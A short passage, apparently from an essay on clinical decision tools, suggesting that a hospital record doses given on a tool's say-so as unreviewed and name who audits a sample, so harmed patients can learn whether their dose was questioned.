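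Some clinicians will trust the tool anyway, and for many routine doses they may be right to. The hospital could record those doses as unreviewed and name the people who check a sample of them. A harmed patient could then at least find out whether anyone had questioned his dose.
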